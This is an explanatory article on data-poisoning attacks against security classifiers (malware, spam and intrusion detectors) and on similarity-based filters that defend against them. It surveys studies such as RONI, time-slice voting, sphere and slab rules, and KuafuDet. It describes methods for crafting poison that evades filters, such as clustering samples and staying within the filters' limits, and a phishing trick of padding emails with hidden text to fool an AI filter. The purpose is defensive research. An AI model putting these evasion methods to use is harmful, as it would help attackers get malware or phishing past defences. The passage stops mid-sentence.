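# Similarity-based filtering and relabelling as defences against poisoned training data in security classifiers

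## How poisoned data reaches a security classifier

A security classifier sorts files, messages or network connections into harmful and harmless ones. Malware detectors, spam filters and network intrusion detectors are all security classifiers. Most modern ones learn from examples. Their makers collect a large set of past samples, give each a label such as "malicious" or "benign", and run a learning algorithm that fits a rule to the labelled set. Much of this training data comes from outside the company that builds the classifier, and some comes from the attackers it is meant to stop. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the trained classifier makes errors the attacker wants.

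A tampered sample often looks out of place in the training data. For example, a program labelled benign is suspicious if the programs most similar to it are all known malware. Similarity-based filters compare each training sample with those most like it and flag the ones that do not fit, which the classifier's maker can then delete or relabel. Researchers have worked on such filters since at least 2008. How well they work depends a good deal on how the poisoned data entered the training set.

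### From a file to a row of numbers

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a malware detector into four stages: collecting files, extracting features from them, training a model on the features, and deploying it. A feature is a single measurement of a sample. For an Android app, it is often the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the answers to 500 questions form a row of 500 ones and zeros. This row represents the app as a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the feature space.

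Software can extract a file's features by reading the file without running it (static analysis) or by running it in a sealed environment and recording what it does (dynamic analysis). Static analysis is quicker and safer, and most detectors rely on it. For an email, the features may be the words in the text; for a network connection, they may be its duration and the number of bytes transferred. The classifier uses only these features, so two programs with identical feature values are the same point during training, even if one steals passwords and the other is harmless.

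Malware authors keep rewriting their programs, so a detector trained on last year's samples tends to do worse on this year's. This is called concept drift, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) note in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that developers have built separate machine-learning tools to detect it. Vendors usually respond to drift by adding newly identified malware to their collection and either retraining at intervals or updating the model as samples arrive, so an attacker who misses one round of training can try again in the next.

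### Where the samples and labels come from

Samples are plentiful. VirusTotal, which runs any uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines, holds more than three billion, according to He and colleagues. VirusShare, a malware repository, holds over 41 million, and AndroZoo, a research collection of Android apps, holds over 24 million. Security products also gather files privately.

Labels are scarce because deciding whether an unfamiliar program is malicious takes a specialist's time. Many developers therefore use the verdicts of VirusTotal's engines, for example by counting a file as malware once a set number of engines flag it. Attackers can manipulate these verdicts. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) showed this for Android apps in *Trust under siege*, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) confirmed it with a test on VirusTotal itself.

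Antivirus companies also use one another's verdicts. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, described how Microsoft's automated system generated detection rules by combining files, reports from customers' machines and rival vendors' verdicts. One company's mistake could therefore become evidence at several others.

Spam filters can get labels from their users. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot, a news site, that Gmail relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback". Every click on "report spam" or "not spam" is in effect a label, and spammers can open email accounts and submit false ones.

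It is less clear how much of a training set an outsider can alter in practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that poisoning research assumes the attacker can alter an impractically large fraction of the data. But their survey covered all kinds of AI work, and a malware feed is probably more exposed than most data sources because it has to accept files from strangers to be useful.

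### Four kinds of poison

| Kind | What the attacker does | Label in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Changes the label and leaves the sample alone | False |
| Camouflaged sample | Gives malware benign features, so that it enters the set as benign | False |
| Clean-label poisoning | Alters the sample's features and leaves the label alone | Correct |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern that the classifier learns to tie to one answer | False or correct |

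These cases leave different evidence for a defender. Malware with a flipped label still has the features of malware, so it sits among other malware in the feature space, where its benign label looks wrong. Camouflage moves the sample towards the benign side, and the further it moves, the less odd the label looks. Clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so a defender has no false label to find.

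"Backdoor" describes an attack's result, while the other three terms describe its method, so the categories overlap. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places most backdoors among attacks that change both features and labels, but also cites one that works through labels alone. A classifier that has learned the backdoor pattern behaves normally on inputs without it, which makes the backdoor hard to notice in ordinary testing.

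An attacker may poison training data to make a detector block legitimate software, rather than to get malware through. A detector that blocks legitimate software loses its users' trust, and the blocked vendors lose business. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless Windows programs until a detector classified them as malware, and found that these did more damage in training data than altered malware did.

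Unlike poisoning, evasion changes only the input at the time of use. In Kozák and Jureček's notation, *f* is the classifier, with *f*(*x*) = 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. In evasion, the attacker looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = 0 although *f*(*x*) = 1, without changing *f*. In poisoning, the attacker replaces the training set *D* with a tampered set *D′*. Training on *D′* produces a different classifier *f′* that gives a different answer on some input *x*, which the attacker need not have changed.

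IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI*, from May 2026, describes an attempt at evasion. Phishers padded their emails with harmless text in type too small to read, in one case an entire romance novel, hoping that an AI filter would judge the whole message innocent. The security company that spotted the trick had not seen it succeed. If such a message did get through, and the filter's maker later collected it as legitimate mail, it would become a camouflaged sample in the next training set, so retraining can turn evasion into poisoning without further effort by the attacker.

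### How often this has happened

There are few publicly documented poisoning attempts against security products. Four stand out, all between 2012 and 2020, and only one was plainly aimed at a classifier that learns from labels.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview from inside Google, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", which is pure label flipping. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gave no figure for how much spam got through as a result.

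The best-described case is from Microsoft, whose antivirus product wrongly flagged three harmless programs on 7 March 2013, including an installer for a Brother printer. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but it had already reached hundreds of thousands of customers. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013) traced the error to hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns, which had arrived the day before. According to the slides of their talk, there were about 300 of these files, and a second wave of some 2,000 junk files from late April nearly caused another false detection. Two crafted files also turned up in the test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that grades antivirus products. The attack targeted a system that writes detection rules automatically, so it is closely related to classifier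 poisoning more than an instance of it.

In a 2015 Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky said that an unknown party had tricked it in November 2012 into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform as malicious. Kaspersky denied allegations by former employees that it had tricked competitors in the same way. Reuters had no evidence tying Kaspersky to the Microsoft case.

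The last episode is an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family on VirusTotal. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of a single file. Some could not run but still counted as ransomware. The catalogue classes this as a real incident by an unknown actor, but the entry doesn't identify any classifier that got worse because of it.

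Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and two (1.4%) described poisoning. In one case, a partner firm's employees sabotaged the labelling because they feared automation. Another respondent recalled something like poisoning in a malware classifier, where an over-represented malware family had skewed the model, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

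That anecdote suggests caution about the low count, because poisoning and ordinary bad data can produce the same symptoms, and a company won't find an attacker unless it looks for one. When Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that someone had used Microsoft's product as a weapon, they found six suspicious events and nothing conclusive. With so few real cases to study, researchers have had to test nearly all their filters on poisoned data they made themselves.

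### Comparing two samples

Every similarity-based filter needs a way to put a number on "alike". Take two Android apps and six yes-or-no features:

| Feature | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the contact list | 1 | 1 |
| Sends text messages | 1 | 1 |
| Starts when the phone starts | 1 | 0 |
| Reads the phone's serial number | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the camera | 0 | 1 |

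The Jaccard index divides the number of features both apps have by the number that at least one of them has, giving 3/6 = 0.50. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared features by the square root of the product of the two apps' feature counts, giving 3/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67. For yes-or-no features, both measures run from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (only for identical rows). Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, which for yes-or-no features is the square root of the number of features that differ, here √3 ≈ 1.73. A smaller distance means the apps are more alike.

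The measures can give very different results. Two apps with one feature each and nothing in common are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, which is closer than A and B by Euclidean distance, but their Jaccard and cosine similarities are both 0. If an attacker adds twelve harmless features to malware that has four, its Jaccard similarity to the original falls to 4/16 = 0.25, but its cosine similarity only to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.50.

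The simplest way to turn similarity into a decision is a vote among the k nearest neighbours (k-NN). Suppose app A is labelled "benign" and k is five. The filter computes A's similarity to the other samples and keeps the five closest, with Jaccard values of 0.83, 0.67, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. Four of these are labelled "malicious" and one "benign", so the filter flags A by majority vote. A cautious designer might require a unanimous vote, in which case the filter would not flag A.

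The neighbours' labels may also be false. An attacker who submits a dozen near-copies of A, all labelled benign, can supply all five of its neighbours. Some filters therefore draw neighbours only from a verified set, a small group of samples whose labels someone has checked independently.

After flagging sample A, the defender can either delete it from the training set or keep it and change its label to "malicious". If A is malware with a flipped label, relabelling is better because it gives the classifier a correct example, while deletion only removes a wrong one. But if A is a harmless messaging app that resembles malware, deletion loses one clean sample, while relabelling adds a false label to the training set, which is what a label-flipping attacker tries to do. Clean-label poison already has correct labels, so relabelling can only make them wrong.

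### Measuring a filter

Suppose a training set contains 80 poisoned samples and a filter flags 50 samples, 40 of them poisoned. The filter's recall, the share of poisoned samples it catches, is 40/80, or 50%. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is 40/50, or 80%. The 10 clean samples it flagged are false alarms. When poison is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if the filter rarely makes mistakes.

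A false positive is a benign input that the finished classifier classifies as malicious, as happened to Microsoft's customers with Brother printers. A false alarm happens earlier, in the training data, and may do no visible harm. But false alarms can lead to false positives, because a filter that relabels enough harmless apps as malware will teach the classifier to block similar apps.

Researchers measure whether an attack worked by its success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the trained classifier misclassifies as the attacker intended. Recall and precision don't measure this. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added disguised malware with false labels, equal to 0.5% of the data, to a malware detector's training set. Retraining on the poisoned set raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%. The starting figure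 matters because more than a quarter of the files already evaded the detector before the poisoning.

Because such a small dose can be enough, a filter must catch nearly all the poisoned samples. If an attacker poisons 5% of a training set and a filter with 90% recall catches nine in ten of the poisoned samples, about 0.5% of the data is still poisoned. The attack still works if the remaining samples are as potent as Košťál and Jureček's.

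## Outlier filters for spam and network data, and the attacks that passed them

Cleaning a training set by comparing its samples with one another began in pattern recognition, without attackers in mind. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, described it for tasks such as reading handwriting and decoding Morse code, where a person labels examples and a program gives each new sample the label of the nearest one. A single odd example can mislead such a program, so Wilson removed the odd ones first.

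Researchers now call this the edited nearest neighbour rule. After taking a k-NN vote on every sample, with ties broken at random, the program deletes the samples whose label disagrees with the vote. Some later methods change the label instead. Wilson calculated how well the rule performs when the number of samples is very large. In one example with two slightly overlapping classes, the best possible rule would be wrong about 2.3% of the time. After editing with k = 3, the error was roughly 2.5%.

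Wilson's proof assumes that the samples are independent. Honest labelling mistakes roughly fit that assumption, but a batch of near-copies from an attacker doesn't. In 2008, two groups of security researchers published methods for cleaning training data, one for spam filters and one for network monitors.

### Testing what each email does to accuracy

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines a message's word scores to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure. The researchers added spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to the training data. This raised those words' spam scores, so legitimate mail scored more like spam. With 1% of the training messages under the attacker's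 control, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack emails were correctly labelled as spam, so this was clean-label poisoning.

Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each new message does to the classifier:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail, and do this five times.
2. For each draw, train SpamBayes on the 20 messages and count its errors on the 50.
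3. Add the new message to the 20, train again and count again.
4. Average the change in errors over the five draws, and reject the message if the increase is too large.

If *T*ᵢ is the i-th set of 20 training messages and *E*ᵢ counts the errors on the matching 50, the impact of a message *m* is

impact(*m*) = (1/5) Σᵢ [*E*ᵢ(*T*ᵢ ∪ {*m*}) − *E*ᵢ(*T*ᵢ)].

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the word-stuffing attack, with 15 repetitions of each. It caught every attack email and raised no false alarms. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between the two numbers separated the attacks from ordinary spam.

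This was a small test against a crude attack. In a larger test by members of the same group, RONI wrongly flagged about 3% of clean mail, and their unoptimised version made training about a hundred times slower. RONI also tests messages one at a time, so it lets through any message that does less damage than the threshold, and it doesn't add up the damage from many such messages.

RONI failed against focused attacks. Suppose a contractor wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. The 50 validation messages probably include nothing like the bid, so adding the spam barely changes the error count. In the larger test, RONI caught between 7% and 25% of such messages, depending on how many of the target's words the attacker had guessed. This is a serious gap for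 malware detection, because an attacker often wants to get one particular program through and has no reason to damage the classifier's accuracy on anything else.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the poisoned emails in the training data and recalculating the score thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. SpamBayes then never classed legitimate mail as spam, but it classed almost all real spam as "unsure" even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail.

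### Voting by time slice

Some network intrusion detectors learn a model of normal traffic from unlabelled data and raise an alert on anything that doesn't fit. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. *Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, starts from the observation that, over several weeks of traffic, any particular attack usually appears in only a few short periods.

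They cut the training traffic into slices of about three hours and trained a small model on each. They then tested every packet (a small unit of network data) against all the models. If *L*ⱼᵢ is 1 when model *i* classes packet *j* as abnormal and 0 otherwise, the packet's score is

score(*j*) = (1/*W*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *L*ⱼᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *i* and *W* is the sum of the weights. The weights can be equal, or they can reflect how many packets each model was trained on. The packet stays in the training set if its score is no higher than a threshold *V*. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted models and *V* is 0.45. If an attack occurred in five of the slices, the other 95 models should flag it, giving a score of 0.95, and the filter removes it. To stay in, the attack would need at least 55 of the models to class it as normal.

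Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of real traffic from three servers, about four million packets. They trained the small models on 300 hours, filtered another 100 hours to train the final detector, and tested it on the last 100. They used two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which model the byte sequences inside packets.

| Detector and server | Attack packets detected, without filter | With filter | False positives, without filter | With filter |
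|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

The improvement in detection is large, but it is based on 250 attack packets, and the attacks the researchers identified in the traffic all targeted one brand of forum software. Even a low false positive rate also produces many false alarms. On the www server, 0.34% of some 656,000 packets is about 2,200 harmless packets, compared with 70 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending every suspicious packet to a slower, heavily monitored copy of the server to check whether it did harm.

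The filter is also designed to discard harmless but unusual data, such as the random strings in web cookies. On www1, the model that Anagram built from the discarded traffic contained 2.3 million distinct byte sequences, about twice as many as the model built from the remaining traffic. On www, the model of the discarded traffic contained 0.2 million and the model of the remaining traffic contained 1.3 million. How much clean data this kind of filter discards therefore depends heavily on how regular that data is.

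To test the defence when the timing assumption fails, the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They also put 20 copies of malicious code into each of 100 slices, using a tool to make every copy look different. This disguise made the poison easier to remove. The vote rejected all 100 copies in the traffic to be filtered, because the small models had been trained on nothing similar enough to recognise them.

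To remove persistent attacks that had come to look normal at one site, they proposed that several sites share models of the traffic they had discarded. With one server poisoned and the other two clean, this brought detection back to 100%. A quick version took 14 seconds on www1 but raised false positives from 0.10% to 0.24%, while a slower one took 33 minutes and left them at 0.10%. The method depends on the other sites being clean and honest, since a dishonest participant could share a model that strips out legitimate traffic. *Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating*, a follow-up by Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009), looked at automating the calibration that such detectors otherwise need from an expert.

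### Distance from the centre of a class

The 2008 studies tested their filters against attacks the researchers had thought of, which leaves open how the filters would do against a cleverer one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to calculate the most damage any attack could do to a classifier behind a given filter. They chose two simple filters based on class centres. A class centre is the average position of the samples with the same label.

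Let μ be the centre of the class that a sample *x* is labelled with, and let ν be the centre of the other class. The sphere rule keeps the sample if it is close enough to its own centre:

‖*x* − μ‖ ≤ *r*.

The slab rule measures distance only along the line between the two centres:

|⟨*x* − μ, μ − ν⟩| ≤ *s*.

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The defender sets the limits *r* and *s* for each class, for example so that the filter removes a fixed share of the data.

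Suppose there are only two features, the benign centre is at (0, 0), the malicious centre is at (4, 0), *r* is 3.5 and *s* is 8. A typical malware sample with its label flipped to benign sits at (4, 0) and fails both rules, with a distance of 4 and a slab value of 16. A sample at (3, 0) labelled benign passes the sphere rule but fails the slab rule, because 3 × 4 = 12. A sample at (0, 3) labelled benign passes both, with a distance of 3 and a slab value of 0, because it is not displaced towards the malicious centre.

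Steinhardt and colleagues applied both rules together, then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They computed an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do with samples that pass the filter, and built an attack that came close to it. The limit is approximate and assumes that the training data resembles the test data and that the filter doesn't remove much clean data that the classifier needs.

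The filter first used the true centres, which no real defender has. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (dogs and fish), the classifier's error never rose above 4%, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. When the filter instead used centres estimated from the poisoned data, as a real defender's would have to, the same amount of poison raised the error from about 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish.

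The example above shows why. Suppose there are 100 clean benign samples around (0, 0) and the attacker adds 30 more, labelled benign, at (0, 4). These are outside the true sphere, which has a radius of 3.5. But they move the average of all 130 samples to about (0, 0.92), which is only 3.08 away from them, so they pass. They also tilt the line between the centres, which can let other poisoned samples through. A sample at (2.3, 2.6) labelled benign has a slab value of 9.2 with the true centres, which is over the limit, but about 7.7 with the estimated ones, which is under it.

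This attack needs a lot of poison. If the attacker adds three samples at (0, 4) instead of 30, the centre moves by only 0.12 and the sphere rule removes them. Even with estimated centres, Steinhardt and colleagues could guarantee a low error on both image datasets as long as the poison was no more than 5%.

On text, however, even a filter that used the true class centres didn't stop the attack. Poison equal to 3% of a set of IMDB film reviews raised the error in classifying reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, and the two class centres are close together, so an attacker has a lot of room to place harmful samples within the filter's limits. Malware features are probably more like text than like images of digits, since they also tend to be long lists of mostly absent properties.

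### Attacks built to pass five filters

The following year, the same three researchers attacked five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Each filter scores every sample and discards the most unusual 5% of each class.

| Filter | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the class centre (the sphere rule) |
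| Slab | Distance along the line between the centres |
| Loss | How badly a classifier trained on all the data fits the sample |
| SVD | How much of the sample lies outside the main patterns of variation in the data |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour |

Unlike Wilson's rule, this k-NN filter uses only distance and ignores labels, so malware that sits among other malware passes as normal even if its label has been flipped.

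All five filters estimate what is normal from data that already contains the poison. The researchers assumed a strong attacker who sees the clean training data and the test set, knows how the defender trains the classifier, and can add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The researchers ran each filter separately against the same poison, and counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage whichever filter the defender used.

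| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (4,137 emails, spam or legitimate) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (25,000 film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (1,800 photographs) | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten digits) | 1% | Little change |

Enron is the dataset closest to a real security product. About 30% of its training emails are spam, so a filter that let everything through would be wrong about 30% of the time, and the 24% error under poisoning is not much better. Even 1% poison raised the error to 13%. Results on MNIST-1-7 changed little, which agrees with the earlier guarantee for small doses.

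None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, and a version of label flipping did far less damage than their new attacks, which did get through. Outlier filters therefore work against attackers who don't try to evade them.

One way to evade these filters is to put the poisoned samples close together. A k-NN filter flags isolated samples, and a sample with five near-copies beside it isn't isolated, however far the group is from everything else. Clusters also help against the loss filter, because a classifier is more likely to fit a group than a single stray sample, and against the SVD filter, because a group is more likely to count as one of the data's main patterns. Cretu and colleagues found the same weakness when they repeated one packet in every slice.

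Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, clustering poisoned samples makes them essentially no less effective. If the filter's limits are fixed and each class's permitted region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), an attacker can do as much with copies of two samples, one in each class, as with many different samples. Deleting exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can make the copies slightly different.

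The other idea is to keep the poison inside the filter's limits. Clustering the poison doesn't get it past the L2 and slab filters, because poison that makes up 3% of the data can barely move a class centre. But this stability also makes the limits easy to predict, so an attacker can estimate them and look for the most harmful samples that still fall inside. On Enron, attacks that updated the estimated limits as the poison changed caused only a few percentage points more error than attacks that used limits from the clean data.

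The L2 filter was essential, because without it a poisoned sample can be arbitrarily far from the rest of the data and have an arbitrarily large effect. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error on Enron by a few percentage points, while the k-NN and SVD filters contributed almost nothing.

The loss filter worked best when the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the classifier. Koh and colleagues built poison for one version of the Enron classifier, then changed the defender's training to use a different loss function or a faster, less exact method. Four of the filters did no better than before, but the loss filter now reduced the damage considerably. This suggests that keeping training details private helps the defender somewhat, although a determined attacker may work them out.

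Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to form sentences, so a person reading them might well have noticed something odd. A malware author would face an even harder task, since the poison must be a real file. The experiments covered only linear classifiers and left open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks. On the other hand, the attacks aimed to raise the error on all emails, which is harder than getting a single chosen message or program through.

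### What changed afterwards

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) rejected the centre-based sphere and slab rules as not viable because of the IMDB result, and treated a method called Trim as the state of the art. Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the samples that the model fits best, and repeats this until the selection stops changing. It is therefore similar to the loss filter, and Koh and colleagues had already shown that poison can be made to fit the poisoned model well.

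Another response was to keep poison out of the filter's reference data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studied the distance and slab rules for classifiers that learn from a continuous stream of data, and assumed that the defender had set up both rules on clean data beforehand. The attacker could know the limits but not change them. This stops poison from shifting the centres, but the IMDB result shows that poison can still do harm inside limits based on the true centres.

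Filters that look for isolated samples also remained in use. *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* protected an intrusion detector with DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups samples in dense regions and treats the rest as noise. Poison had cut the detector's accuracy to 50% in most settings, and filtering brought it back close to the original level or above it. But clustered poison also forms dense groups, so this result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows that the defender uses DBSCAN. Koh and colleagues had argued that every new filter should be tested against attacks designed to evade it, and malware researchers ran tests of that kind in 2026.

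Koh and colleagues also considered filters that compare new samples only with a verified set, so that an attacker's copies don't count as neighbours. But a defender with a large verified set could train the classifier on that alone. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small verified set can stop an attacker without also rejecting clean samples that look unfamiliar.

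## KuafuDet: comparing apps with the classifier's most confident cases

KuafuDet, an Android malware detector, uses the apps its classifier is most confident about as references, rather than a verified set. It assumes these apps are not poisoned, compares the rest of the training set with them, and relabels suspicious apps as malware.

KuafuDet's developers first presented the idea as a poster at MobiCom, a mobile computing conference, in 2016. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) then described and tested the full system in *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, which the journal *Computers & Security* printed in 2018.

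The researchers started from malware that their earlier detector, StormDroid, had wrongly classified as benign. One malicious app, called Polaris Office, requested seven permissions that it never used. When the researchers deleted those requests, StormDroid classified the app correctly. Another, SecondLock, kept some of its code in a file disguised as a PNG image. Deleting five unused permissions moved it closer to being classified as malicious, but StormDroid still passed it until the researchers also counted the hidden code. KuafuDet searches for camouflaged samples like these, which mix malicious and benign features.

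### Features and classifiers

Chen and colleagues began with 564 features and kept 195. Of these, 175 are yes-or-no facts about what an app contains:

- 61 permissions
- 12 intents, which are messages that parts of apps send one another
- 5 hardware requirements, such as a camera
- 97 API calls, which are requests to Android's built-in functions, such as the one that sends a text message

The other 20 are sequences, meaning several operations in a fixed order, such as building a download request and then queuing it.

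To choose features, the researchers combined manual selection with information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Information gain alone wasn't enough, because some features score well but occur in only a small part of the malware. On a public dataset from Drebin, an earlier Android detector, the 195 selected features gave 96.55% accuracy, all 564 gave 95.80%, and 500,000 of Drebin's own features gave 93.90%. A short list probably also gives an attacker less freedom in crafting poisoned samples than the 89,527 words in Steinhardt and colleagues' film reviews.

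KuafuDet can use a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest (many decision trees that vote), or k-NN as its malware classifier. The filter is a separate component.

### The camouflage detector

Chen and colleagues call the filter a camouflage detector. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled apps.
2. Find the apps farthest from the decision boundary on each side, and pick reference apps from among them by hand.
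3. Measure how similar each training app is to the references, using the Jaccard index, a weighted version of it, and cosine similarity.
4. Mark an app as a suspect if any one of the three measures falls between a lower and an upper limit.
5. Relabel the suspects as malicious and retrain the classifier.

The process repeats at intervals, and the researchers call this self-adaptive learning. KuafuDet also classifies new apps from online stores and adds those it identifies as malware to the training set, along with apparently benign ones that the camouflage detector flags as suspicious. The researchers update the references as the training set changes. On one server, the whole process took under three seconds per app, or roughly 31,000 apps a day.

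Apps far from the boundary are a good choice because a classifier makes most of its ordinary mistakes on borderline cases, and its most confident answers are usually right. But distance from the boundary is easy to define only for the SVM. Chen and colleagues say that all three classifiers use the corresponding distance, without explaining what it is for a random forest or for k-NN. One natural choice would be the share of trees or neighbours that agree.

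The filter flags an app if any one of its three measures does, so it catches more camouflaged malware than any single measure would, but it also produces the false alarms of all three. If each measure wrongly flagged a different 2% of the clean apps, the filter would wrongly flag 6% of them.

Chen and colleagues leave out some details needed to rebuild the filter: the limits, the number of references, and how they combine similarity to the malicious references with similarity to the benign ones. They also write that a low threshold probably leads to more missed malware and a high one to less, but the opposite is true for a rule that flags apps above a similarity threshold.

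### The weighted measure, worked through

The weight of a feature is the share of all apps that have it. If *J*ₖ is the weight of feature *k*, the similarity between apps *a* and *b* is

*W*(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ *J*ₖ · 1(*a*ₖ = *b*ₖ = 1) / Σₖ *J*ₖ.

The term 1(*a*ₖ = *b*ₖ = 1) equals 1 if both apps have feature *k* and 0 otherwise. The numerator sums the weights of the shared features, and the denominator sums all the weights, including those of features that neither app has.

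Take eight invented features, one malicious reference, one benign reference, and a piece of malware that its author pads with harmless features:

| Feature | Weight | Malicious reference | Benign reference | Malware | Padded malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the internet | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts when the phone starts | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the contact list | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
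| Sends text messages | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the phone vibrate | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the camera | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses Bluetooth | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sets the wallpaper | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 2.8. The malware shares four features with the malicious reference, with a combined weight of 1.8, so their similarity is 1.8/2.8 ≈ 0.64. It shares only internet use with the benign reference, which gives 0.9/2.8 ≈ 0.32. After padding, the three measures change like this:

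| Measure | To malicious reference, before | After | To benign reference, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Padding halves the Jaccard similarity to known malware but doesn't change the weighted similarity, whose denominator is fixed. An attacker can lower the weighted similarity by hiding features, but not by adding them. If the malware moved its contact-reading and text-sending code into a disguised file, as SecondLock did with some of its code, the similarity would fall to 1.3/2.8 ≈ 0.46. Chen and colleagues say that KuafuDet also extracts features from code packed in this way, which would make hiding them harder.

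Because the denominator is fixed, an app with many features scores as similar to every reference, malicious or benign, so large harmless apps can look suspicious. The weights also favour common features. In the example, internet use counts four and a half times as much as sending text messages, although almost every app uses the internet and sending text messages is a better sign of malware.

Chen and colleagues introduced the weights because the plain Jaccard index treats an app that calls a function 10 times the same as one that calls it 100 times. The weighted version doesn't solve that problem, because it still records only whether a feature is present. Its sum also runs over 175 features, the number left when the 20 sequences are excluded. The simulated attacks altered only those 175 features because the sequences are harder to disguise. So the measure seems to ignore the features that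 the attacks didn't change.

### Three attackers

The researchers collected 252,900 Android apps, of which 10,400 were malicious. They trained on 16,000 apps, half of them malicious. They reported testing on 4,000, but their breakdown of 2,400 benign and 2,000 malicious apps adds up to 4,400. Chen and colleagues' journal version has the same discrepancy.

They simulated three attackers, each with a setting between 0 and 1 for how freely it can change an app's features. The weak attacker (0.33) knows nothing about the training data and adds random features with false labels. The middle attacker (0.67), which the researchers call "strong", knows the features and has the public training data, but can change only some features. The strongest (1) knows the full feature set and can make malicious and benign apps look almost identical.

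The weak attacker did little damage, lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points for every classifier. The other two did much more:

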